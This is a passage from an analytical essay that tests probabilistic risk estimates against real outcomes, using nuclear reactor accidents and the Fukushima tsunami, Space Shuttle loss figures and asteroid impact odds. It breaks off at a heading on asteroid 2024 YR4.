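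The study's estimate of even odds of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, for 388 reactors, is equivalent to one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. People sometimes cite the study as a check on core damage frequencies, but it doesn't provide one, because most core melts would cost far less than Fukushima and some of the events in the data did not involve a reactor core.

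Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence that the industry had learned from experience in two lists of lesser accidents. They found no improvement in the list compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper. In Sovacool's list, the accident rate fell from 10 to 4 per 1,000 reactor-years between 1963 and 2010, a modest gain for an industry whose experience had grown 150-fold. Neither list is a reliable sample. Sovacool's includes 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or Americans reported more of them. If reporting also improved over time, the fall in the recorded rate would understate the learning.

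Near misses are better evidence, at least in the United States, where the law requires operators to report them. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) added up the conditional probabilities of core damage from American precursors, as Minarick and Kukielka had done for the 1970s. They found that the frequency of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Their average since 1980 is about 1 in 17,000, similar to what American plants calculate for themselves. These results are the strongest argument against applying the historical rate to today's reactors. Two of the researchers had also written the cost study, and their co-authors included an engineer from a Swiss nuclear plant.

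The check is not fully independent, however, because analysts need a PRA model to calculate how close each near miss came to disaster. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC's models had not included 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Excluding the events of March 2011, they estimated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 7,000 for Japan, South Korea and India together, not far from western Europe's 1 in 9,000. Including those events raised the estimate to about 1 in 740. Earlier near misses had therefore given little sign that Japan's coastal plants were in unusual danger.

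### What PRA specialists reply

According to the 2015 paper by Wheatley and colleagues, PRA specialists also respond that most published assessments cover only normal operation, or only failures that begin inside the plant. On this view, critics who compare these assessments with all accidents are comparing part of the risk with the whole. The specialists consider the method sound and think analysts should apply it more widely.

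The reply is correct about many published figures. A PRA that omits floods can still help an engineer choose which pump to improve. But officials have often presented such figures as the plant's overall risk, or claimed even less risk. Raju quotes a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission who put the chance of a nuclear accident in India at "1-in-infinity".

A world average also does not describe any particular plant. Calculated frequencies differ by up to a factor of 100 between plants, partly because some have better equipment or safer sites. If ninety of a hundred reactors have a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and the other ten have a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 9,200. An observer who saw only the accidents would think that most operators had underestimated their risk by a factor of ten, even though ninety had estimated it correctly.

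Raju mainly disputed the figures for new designs, such as 1 in 1.4 million for the French EPR. Raju calculated that even if safety had improved by up to fifty times since the first commercial reactors, the probability that the true rate is so low is less than one in a billion. This result depends heavily on the limit of fifty. With the fastest improvement the model allows, the rate at the end of 2012 would still have been about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 32,000, so a rate below one in a million was almost impossible from the start. No EPR had yet operated, and the record of older reactors can't establish how safe it is, but that record is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before believing that a new reactor is hundreds of times safer than the old ones.

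### The tsunami heights at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) first designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.122 metres, the height measured nearby after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The company cut the site, a bluff about 30 metres high, down to 10 metres, partly to make it easier to land equipment and pump seawater. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) traces the later tsunami estimates. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method, in which engineers took the largest known tsunami for each stretch of coast, modelled the earthquake behind it, and varied the position and angle of the fault to allow for error. TEPCO used this method to estimate a height of 5.7 metres, which it raised to 6.1 metres in 2009 with better data on the seabed and tides. The wave in 2011 was about 13 metres high.

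Varying the fault gave some margin around the recorded earthquakes, but could not produce an earthquake much larger than any on record. TEPCO's calculations for Daiichi used a magnitude of about 7.5, and the 2011 earthquake released well over a hundred times as much energy as an earthquake of that size.

TEPCO had already calculated a higher figure. The government's earthquake research body had warned that a "tsunami earthquake", which raises a larger wave than its magnitude would suggest, could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. In 2008 TEPCO ran a trial calculation assuming such an earthquake off Fukushima, where none was on record. The calculated tsunami height was 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the shore and up to 15.7 metres where the water would run up onto the site. TEPCO set the result aside, saying there was no reasonable model of the earthquake source. A second trial,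 based on research into a tsunami in the year 869, gave about 9 metres, and the company decided to look for old tsunami deposits before acting on it.

The lack of data from which to model a large earthquake at that spot was weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, even four hundred years of complete records without such an earthquake would exclude only rates above about 1 in 130 per year, and a nuclear plant has to withstand much rarer events. Synolakis and Kânoğlu were writing after the disaster, and engineers can always imagine a worse wave, but this warning was unusually specific. It concerned one site and came from the company's own calculation, which showed water rising above the ground on which the reactors stood.

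A wave of about the same height hit the Onagawa plant, further north. When its owner, Tohoku Electric, was planning the plant in 1968, a committee judged from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the likely maximum was about 3 metres. The committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights were unknown, and the company built at 14.8 metres, though nobody had calculated the probability of such a large wave. The earthquake lowered the site by a metre, which left a margin of less than a metre, but the main wave did not reach the reactors.

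At Fukushima Daiichi, a single tsunami wave stopped 12 of the 13 backup generators within minutes. This was a common-cause failure, and most of the generators were in basements. Raju points out that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, and the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

### How the choice of earthquakes fixed the probability

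A probabilistic tsunami study might not have helped. In *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017) calculated what such a study could have concluded on 10 March 2011, the day before the earthquake. Two of them worked for Japan's new nuclear regulator. In such a study, an analyst lists the earthquakes that could cause a tsunami, assigns each a frequency, simulates the wave it would send to a chosen point, and adds up how often the water would exceed each height. Sugino and colleagues did this twice for a point off Fukushima where the sea is 150 metres deep.

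The first calculation used the earthquakes that the government's experts had foreseen before 2011, with magnitudes based on the largest known in each area. The second divided the plate boundary into 22 segments and allowed neighbouring segments to break together, which gave 93 possible earthquakes with magnitudes from 7.9 to 9.6. Where no record of past earthquakes was available, the frequency of large ones was estimated by extrapolating from small and medium ones, because earthquakes become rarer in a regular way as magnitude rises.

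| Yearly chance of a higher wave | Old set of earthquakes | New set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 m | 25 m |

In 2011 the wave at this point was 6.9 metres high. The yearly probability of a wave that high was less than 1 in a million under the old set and roughly 1 in 1,000 under the new one, or somewhat less, since the table gives 4 metres for a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand.

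Sugino and colleagues allowed for a wider range of error in the simulated wave heights in the old calculation than in the new one, using values from the engineers' standard method. This made little difference, because the old calculation's list of possible earthquakes included none large enough to produce a wave like that of 2011. The choice of earthquakes had largely determined the probability of such a wave, and the rest of the calculation only made it look precise. This is an acute case of the completeness problem, because the missing item was a larger version of something already on the list.

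The old list did include tsunami earthquakes of the kind TEPCO had modeled in a 2008 trial run. An analyst using the list would still have given the 2011 wave a probability of less than one in a million, yet the trial run had already shown water on the site. That single scenario, with no probability attached, was a more useful warning to raise the generators than the full hazard curve would have been.

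Some of the improvement comes from hindsight. Sugino and colleagues built their new model after the disaster and used the 2011 earthquake to decide how the fault should slip. But their data on small earthquakes ended in February 2011, so the frequencies did not depend on knowledge of the disaster. Analysts could also have considered joint ruptures earlier. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a well-known Japanese paper that had argued long before the disaster that great earthquakes on the same plate boundary vary in size and that the last one may not be the largest possible. If analysts had accepted a figure near 1 in 1,000 for such a wave and recognised that it would flood the generators, this one cause would have put the plant far above the guideline of 1 in 10,000 for all causes combined.

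### Japan's low figures in 2026

After Fukushima, Japan's regulator required operators to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment every five years and publish it. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (2026), Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues compared the results for 11 Japanese pressurised-water reactors with those for 26 American ones of the same generation. They included only failures inside the plant at full power, and subtracted the contribution of internal flooding where they could. The average core damage frequency was about 1 in 400,000 per reactor-year for the Japanese reactors and 1 in 42,000 for the American ones. The reported figures for some of the old Japanese plants were as low as those for new American designs.

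Narukawa and colleagues found that differences between the plants only partly explain why the calculated frequencies are lower for Japan than for the United States. The backup facilities that Japan required after 2011 lower the calculated frequency by about a factor of two. Automatic switching of the emergency cooling supply helps at some Japanese plants, but some American plants have it too. The American assessments are mostly older, but the later ones do not show clearly lower figures. Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for several important components, including emergency diesel generators and some pumps, and for some items the difference is about tenfold. They conclude that the low figures mostly reflect data, assumptions and modelling choices, and should not be read as direct measures of safety.

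This is an inference from published documents. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun the Japanese models with American failure rates, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the data. They also could not examine how each country treats human error, maintenance or common-cause failures. Some of the difference in failure rates may be real, if Japanese operators maintain their pumps better. The paper also lists the Comanche Peak plant in Texas at about 1 in 820,000, well below the stated minimum for the American group. Correcting this small inconsistency would not close the nearly tenfold gap between the averages.

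The history of the figures supports this suspicion. Estimates for many Japanese plants were even lower in 2004, before Fukushima, and rose in the later assessments, while American estimates have tended to fall since the 1990s. Narukawa and colleagues worry that operators will use an underestimate to show that they already meet a safety goal and need not improve anything. Accident experience will not expose such an error in time, because even if the American average were right for all 11 Japanese reactors, together they would have a core-damage accident from these causes only about once every 3,900 years.

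## The Space Shuttle: loss estimates against 135 flights

The risk estimates for the Space Shuttle could be checked against experience much sooner than those for reactors. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with everyone aboard, Challenger on the 25th flight in January 1986 and Columbia on the 113th in February 2003. Several groups had estimated the chance of a loss per flight before Challenger, and nobody disputes the number of flights or losses. The Shuttle is therefore a better numerical test than reactors, although its flights were not identical trials because NASA kept modifying the vehicle.

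### Apollo's pessimistic figures

NASA had tried PRA on the Apollo Moon programme. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one analysis put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and NASA concluded that careful design mattered, not statistics.

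The Apollo figure was badly wrong because analysts had dealt with uncertainty by entering a cautiously high failure rate for each subsystem, and these overestimates compounded (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001, *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*). To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a spacecraft needs 100 subsystems to work, and each fails on 0.1% of missions. The spacecraft succeeds about 90% of the time. If an analyst enters 3% for each subsystem instead, the calculated chance of success drops to about 5%.

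For the Shuttle, NASA preferred a method without probabilities. Engineers listed the ways each part could fail and put the most dangerous on a Critical Items List, including every part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. Engineers could not tell from the list which items to fix first. As Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out, a very reliable part with no backup can be less dangerous than several unreliable ones that tend to fail together. After Challenger, a review expanded the list from 2,369 items to 4,686.

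### Estimates before Challenger

Some estimates existed anyway, partly because NASA planned to launch a plutonium-powered probe, Galileo, from the Shuttle and had to consider what an accident would release. According to Jones, the first study found that solid-fuel boosters had historically failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA disregarded this record and assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA also required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data, and that those experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. Studies that used such inputs estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at one in several thousand. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes another early estimate, 1 in 35, to Weatherwax.

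The physicist Richard Feynman collected more estimates as a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one. A NASA safety document argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

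The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Over the whole program, the Shuttle's boosters flew 270 times, two per launch, and one failed. That rate is lower than 1 in 50 but far too high to support an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

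Estimates for the main engines differed just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of an engine disaster at 1 in 10,000 per mission, NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, their managers at 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The engines caused neither of the two shuttle losses. At 1 in 300, the chance of 135 flights without an engine disaster is 64%, and at 2 in 100 it is 7%. The consultant's upper figure therefore looks too high, but 135 flights are too few to show which of the other three groups was closest.

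### The test

The table shows what four of the estimates for the whole vehicle imply. The second, 1 in 10,000, was NASA's figure before Challenger, according to Bryan O'Connor, a later NASA director of Shuttle operations, in the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

| Chance of loss per flight | At least one loss in 25 flights | Expected losses in 135 flights | Two or more losses in 135 flights |
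|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.025% | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (O'Connor) | 0.25% | 0.01 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 22% | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 (Weatherwax) | 52% | 3.9 | 90% |

The loss of Challenger alone discredited the managers' figure. A loss within 25 flights was about 900 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as at 1 in 100,000, so even someone who had strongly favoured the managers' figure should have come to prefer the engineers'. The full record is two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' and Weatherwax's estimates are both well inside that interval, though Weatherwax's implied more losses than occurred.

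The 24 successful flights before Challenger were little evidence of how safe the shuttle was. Under the 3/n rule, they excluded only failure rates above about 1 in 8, and a vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk of failure per flight would have had a 79% chance of completing all 24. Officials nevertheless treated success as evidence of safety. The clearest example was their treatment of the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints, which hot gas had eroded on several flights. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep.

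Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion. If a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load, the engineers have no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to fit it were twice as high as the curve. The eroded rings were precursors, in the sense used in the reactor studies. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that Kaplan, who had helped define the risk triplet, later showed that a statistical analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk.

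### The later PRAs

After Challenger, NASA slowly returned to PRA. It commissioned a study before launching Galileo, and in 1995 it paid for the first attempt at a PRA covering every phase of a mission.

| Study | Estimated chance of loss per flight | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo study, 1989 (ascent only) | 1 in 78 | |
| First study of the whole mission, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
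| Limited study, 1998 | 1 in 234 | |
| Full study, 2006 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 45 to 1 in 100 |
| Full study, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 |

The 1995 study's estimate of overall risk, a 1 in 131 chance of loss per flight, held up reasonably well, though its breakdown of causes held up less well. NASA flew 61 more missions after January 1996 and lost one, and the estimate implies a 37% chance of at least one loss over those flights. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the boosters and main engines accounted for 90% of the risk during ascent, but the next fatal damage during ascent came from a piece of foam. The study also left out orbital debris. A National Academies report, which gives the study's median as 1 in 145, found that adding meteoroids and debris nearly doubled the overall risk on some missions.

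In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues wrote that their estimated risk of loss, 1 in 85 per flight, "highly agrees" with flight history, then two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. Almost 200 people had contributed to the model, and outside experts had reviewed it. But its builders knew about both accidents, so the agreement is a weak test of the model. They were also estimating the risk of the repaired vehicle, while the historical rate includes the flights before the repairs.

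### The risk of the first flights

NASA then used the model, and what engineers had learned in 30 years, to calculate the shuttle's risk at important points in its history (Hamlin 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman 2011), citing a newspaper report, gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. Benjamin and colleagues give a slightly lower risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. If these figures are right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of about ten for the early flights, and the managers' estimate by a factor of about ten thousand.

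The retrospective estimates may be somewhat high. At those rates, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of one or none was 25%. The flight record is compatible with the estimates but does not confirm them.

Hamlin found that risk fell mostly in steps after the accidents, rather than smoothly with experience. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, more debris began to hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. The most optimistic of the later PRAs, the 1998 estimate of 1 in 234, dates from about the time of this increase.

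Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a detailed PRA would have found just before Challenger. They kept the model but gave booster failure and debris strikes the low probabilities that engineers assigned them after the repairs, as if neither accident had revealed the danger. They calculated that the actual risk was about five times this hypothetical estimate. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, a careful PRA in January 1986 would have given about 1 in 50. That would still have been too low, but far more useful than 1 in 100,000.

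The factor of five rests on the assumption that analysts would have missed the O-ring problem almost entirely. An analyst who took the eroded rings seriously would have done better. In 2011 the Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time", which is doubtful for the same reason. Nobody could have calculated 1 in 10 with confidence, but Ullian's count and Weatherwax's 1 in 35 were available and pointed to a risk of several per cent.

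Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the ratio of actual to known risk for other rockets when they entered service. The ratio was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and three for the American Atlas. It was about one for Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. A PRA done early in a technology's life is likely to underestimate the total risk because of the completeness problem, especially when the design is new. The size of the correction is uncertain, since Benjamin and colleagues calculated these ratios after failures had revealed the missing risks.

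### The tile study

After Challenger, NASA asked Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study some part of the Shuttle. She expected NASA to work exhaustively on the O-rings, so she chose the heat-shield tiles instead. "Let's try to get the next one," she recalled thinking (Ruvinsky 2003, *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*). She and her graduate student Paul Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990.

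More than 20,000 tiles protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each: that a tile comes off because of debris or a poor bond, that neighbouring tiles follow, that heat burns through the gap, and that the burn destroys a critical system underneath. It found that 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk, so the average tile in that group carried about 32 times the risk of the average tile elsewhere. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. Carnegie Mellon Today's *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result* reports that the worst zones were under the crew compartment and on the undersides of the wings near the fuselage.

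The Shuttle had lost only two tiles in flight by then, one from a weak bond and one from a debris strike, probably by insulation from the external tank. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that Marshall managed the tank while the Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, and that nobody linked the tank to the tile damage until chemists analysed the cavity left by a missing tile. The study recommended that NASA check the bonds of the critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the tank and boosters. Together these steps could cut the risk from tile failure by about 70%. The researchers attributed about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle to the tiles, so by their figures these steps would have lowered the total by only 7%.

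Accounts of NASA's response come mainly from the two researchers. In *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (Stanford Magazine, 2003), Paté-Cornell said that Kennedy tested the most critical zones and that, as she understood it, Marshall reinforced the foam's attachment. Managers at the Johnson Space Center decided the report gave them no reason to change tile maintenance. Fischbeck said that NASA took much of the advice but never completely solved the problem.

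The flight record supports him. Under NASA's design rules, the tank was not supposed to shed any foam, yet Spaceflight Now reported that an average mission came back with about 30 tile marks more than an inch across, and that managers had come to accept this. Investigators later found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with good enough images to check. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of Atlantis's boosters. NASA began an internal study that it expected to finish in mid-February 2003, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported, but Columbia broke up on 1 February. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for it.

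The foam that destroyed Columbia hit the front edge of the left wing, where the heat shield was made of carbon panels, not tiles. The 1990 study had identified the right source of damage but the wrong part of the heat shield. Better tile bonds would not have saved the crew, but reducing the foam that came off the tank might have. The 2006 PRA ranked debris during ascent as the largest single danger, at 1 in 250 per flight, about a quarter of the total risk. By 2009 the estimate had fallen to 1 in 840. Hamlin and colleagues attributed half of the improvement to inspection, repair and rescue in orbit, and half to measures that reduced foam loss.

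## Asteroid impacts: long-run odds, surveys and single-object warnings

NASA kept modifying the Shuttle, so analysts were estimating a risk that changed while they worked. Asteroids are a natural hazard, not a technology, but they make a useful comparison because probability estimates should do at least as well for them as for any other hazard. Studying an asteroid doesn't change its course, astronomers can measure how often impacts happen, and they can often find out within weeks whether a particular asteroid will miss.

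### How analysts build the odds

The long-run odds combine the number of asteroids of each size, the chance that one hits the Earth, and the damage it would do.

Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, explains that lunar crater counts, combined with the ages of rocks brought back by Apollo astronauts, give an impact rate for the Earth and Moon. This is a long-term average, but Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, reports that the rate has varied by little more than a factor of two over the past 3.5 billion years.

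Astronomers must estimate how many asteroids their surveys have missed. *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization* (Harris, Boslough and colleagues, 2015) describes how they do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey detects 500 asteroids of a certain size in two years, and 450 of them were already in the catalogue. The catalogue would then be about 90% complete, and if it listed 900 asteroids of that size, about 1,000 would exist. The true share is somewhat lower because surveys first find the asteroids that are easiest to detect, so astronomers correct the estimate with a simulated survey.

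Analysts estimate the chance of a collision by simulating the orbits of imaginary asteroids, recording how closely they pass the Earth and extrapolating down to the Earth's radius. Chance's *How to Defuse Earth Impact Threat Announcements* (2013) gives a rough formula for the result, 20 × D^−2.4 impacts per year by objects at least D metres across. On average, that is one impact every 66 years for objects at least 20 metres across, one every 7,000 years or so for those at least 140 metres across and one about every 800,000 years for those at least 1 kilometre across.

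The damage is harder to estimate because nobody has witnessed a large impact. In 2004 Chapman complained that researchers kept publishing counts of large asteroids while almost nobody studied the largest source of uncertainty, which was how societies would cope with an impact.

### The Spaceguard survey

In the early 1990s Chapman, the astronomer David Morrison and the risk-perception researcher Paul Slovic compared impacts with other hazards. *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999) summarises the early estimates, which gave a 1 in 1,000 chance per century that an asteroid 1 to 3 kilometres across would strike and cause a climate catastrophe that threatened civilisation. Averaged over time, this came to hundreds of deaths a year. The 2004 review puts the early figure higher, at perhaps 3,000 deaths a year.

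An impact that kills a billion people once in 330,000 years averages 3,000 deaths a year, although in nearly every year an impact kills nobody. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to such averages therefore applies here. Still, the average let officials compare asteroids with airliner crashes, which killed a similar number of people each year.

In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre wide within ten years, through the Spaceguard Survey. A NASA team recalculated the danger in 2003, and Chapman adapted its results, assuming that a tsunami would kill only a tenth of the people in its path because most would escape.

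| Estimate | Average deaths per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Early estimate | about 3,000 | |
| Recalculated, without a survey | 1,090 | 363 to 3,209 |
| Recalculated, with 90% of large asteroids found | 155 | 36 to 813 |

The first fall in the table came from a lower estimate of the number of large asteroids and an increase in the size thought necessary for a global disaster. The second came from the survey. Suppose that 1,000 asteroids each have the same tiny chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. Astronomers calculate the orbits of 900 and find that all will miss. The estimated danger drops by 90%, although the orbits themselves have not changed. The earlier estimate mostly reflected ignorance of those orbits, and the survey removed most of that ignorance. If the survey had found an asteroid on a collision course, the estimate would have jumped. Engineers have no equivalent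 for reactors, because no inspection can show that a given reactor will run for a century without melting down.

In early 2004 astronomers thought that about 1,100 near-Earth asteroids, give or take 200, were larger than 1 kilometre, and they had found 55% of them. By 2014, according to Harris and colleagues, they had found about 90%, some years later than planned. They had probably found all those larger than 4 kilometres, none of which will threaten the Earth in the next century.

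Most of the largest asteroids have been found, and smaller ones make up nearly half of the remaining danger. The NASA team recommended a search starting in 2008 to find 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres, and expected it to take 7 to 20 years and cost $236 million to $397 million. Congress adopted a similar goal, but its completion was repeatedly delayed. NEO Surveyor, NASA's infrared telescope for this search, will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

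### Chelyabinsk and the revised rates

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded above the Russian region of Chelyabinsk with the energy of 400,000 to 500,000 tons of TNT. The blast broke windows across the city and injured about 1,500 people. The asteroid had come from the direction of the Sun, and nobody had seen it before it entered the atmosphere. Astronomers were preparing for a different asteroid, which passed 28,000 kilometres above the Earth that day, as predicted.

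Analysts had expected an impact like Chelyabinsk about once a century and one like the 1908 Tunguska explosion, which flattened 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest, about once every thousand years. Harris and colleagues revised these intervals to 50 and 500 years.

The Chelyabinsk explosion alone could not have justified the change. The chance of at least one such impact in 50 years is 39% at the old rate and 63% at the new one, so the explosion favours the new rate by only 1.6 to 1. Better evidence came from a new estimate based on telescope detections up to August 2014. Earlier telescope surveys had implied only a third or a quarter as many asteroids tens of metres across as records of fireballs did, but the new estimate agreed with those records. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different sources of error.

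The old estimates stated their uncertainty well. In 2004 Chapman warned that the impact rates for objects of 10 to 200 metres were the least certain, with an uncertainty approaching a factor of ten. A revision by a factor of two is well within that range.

The early estimate of the impact rate for large asteroids seems to have been too high. In 1998 Chapman estimated that objects over 1 kilometre hit Earth once in 100,000 years, about eight times the rate from the formula in Chance. The formula is only approximate, but Harris and colleagues estimated that objects over 300 metres hit once in 70,000 years, and only a small minority of those objects are as large as a kilometre. The case for the survey was therefore weaker than it looked in the 1990s, but at a few million dollars a year the survey was probably still worth funding.

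The damage models were less accurate than the estimated impact rates. The NASA team concluded in 2003 that asteroids under 40 metres would explode high in the atmosphere and do little harm. The Chelyabinsk asteroid was half that size, and its shallow path spread the energy over hundreds of kilometres. Harris and colleagues think that a slightly different path would almost certainly have caused massive casualties.

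A scenario that Chapman described in 2004 came closer to what happened at Chelyabinsk. In it, a 30–40 metre object explodes without warning 15 kilometres up, damages weak buildings as far as 20 kilometres away and might make soldiers think they are under attack. Chelyabinsk is not far from a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, but the sky was clear and people could see the fireball. Harris and colleagues worry about what might have happened had it been cloudy. Chapman's paper contained only three scenarios, chosen from a larger set, so this was not a chance match from a long list of hazards.

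### Why the odds rise before they vanish

A warning about a single asteroid uses a different kind of probability. After a few nights of observation, many slightly different orbits fit the data. Small differences in speed add up over the years, so by the date of a possible impact the asteroid could be anywhere along a long, thin track. Monitoring systems sample the possible orbits and calculate the share that hit the Earth.

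Suppose the track is 400,000 kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. The chance of impact is 13,000/400,000, or about 3%. New observations then halve the track. The chance doubles to 6.5% if the Earth is still on the track and falls to zero if it is not. The table follows 32 asteroids that start with a 3% chance of impact, as observations repeatedly halve each track.

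| Length of track | Odds if the Earth is still on it | Asteroids still listed |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 km | 3% | 32 |
| 200,000 km | 6.5% | 16 |
| 100,000 km | 13% | 8 |
| 50,000 km | 26% | 4 |
| 25,000 km | 52% | 2 |
| 12,500 km | about 100% | 1 |

If 32 asteroids each have a 1-in-32 chance of hitting Earth, one should hit on average. If further observations rule out 16 of them and double the odds for the other 16, then 15 of those 16 should still miss. A rise in the odds therefore does not mean that they will keep rising, and a fall to zero does not show that the earlier figure was a mistake.

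The article in Chance proposes another way to read such warnings. Monitoring systems list hundreds of newly found asteroids a year as possible impactors, but very few asteroids large enough to matter hit Earth. Dividing the rate of real impacts by the rate of listings gives the chance that a typical listed asteroid will hit. This is a sensible check on the list as a whole, but it ignores what astronomers know about each orbit. An asteroid with a 1 in 40 chance of impact deserves more attention than one of the same size with a 1 in a billion chance.

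Some warnings are mistakes. In March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide, 1997 XF11, was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in 2028. He had not asked anyone outside the clearing house to check the calculation. Marsden gave no odds, but other astronomers worked out from the stated distances that the chance of impact was at least 1 in 1,000. They treated the region of possible positions as a circle, although it was far from circular. Chapman reports that two scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then found that the chance was effectively zero, using only observations that had been available for a month.

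### Apophis

The asteroid now called Apophis, more than 300 metres across, caused a larger alarm in December 2004, described in *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids* (Chesley, 2006). The first automatic calculation, on 20 December, put the chance of an impact on 13 April 2029 at 0.02%. As astronomers corrected faulty measurements from June and added new ones, the odds rose to 0.4% on 23 December, 1.6% the next day and 2.7% on 27 December. That day two astronomers found the asteroid in archive images from March, and the extra three months of data ruled out the impact.

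Binzel (2004), in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, a statement for the International Astronomical Union, put the peak odds of the predicted impact at about ten times the odds of a random impact by a similar object before 2029. With the 2015 rate for objects over 300 metres, the ratio would be about seventy. Either way, astronomers had good reason to pay attention to Apophis while expecting it to miss.

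The March images correctly indicated that Apophis would miss the Earth in 2029, but they overestimated the distance. They implied that it would pass 10.1 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, with a three-sigma range of 7.5 to 12.7. In January 2005 radar gave 5.6, and by August the estimate was 5.89. The first estimate was wrong by nearly five standard errors, which random error would produce about once in a million times. Chesley traces the discrepancy to a systematic error in the five March measurements, whose errors had been assumed to be independent. An impact in 2029 remained ruled out despite the error, and *On the sensitivity of Apophis’ 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) confirms that the asteroid will miss by a safe margin.

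### 2024 YR4

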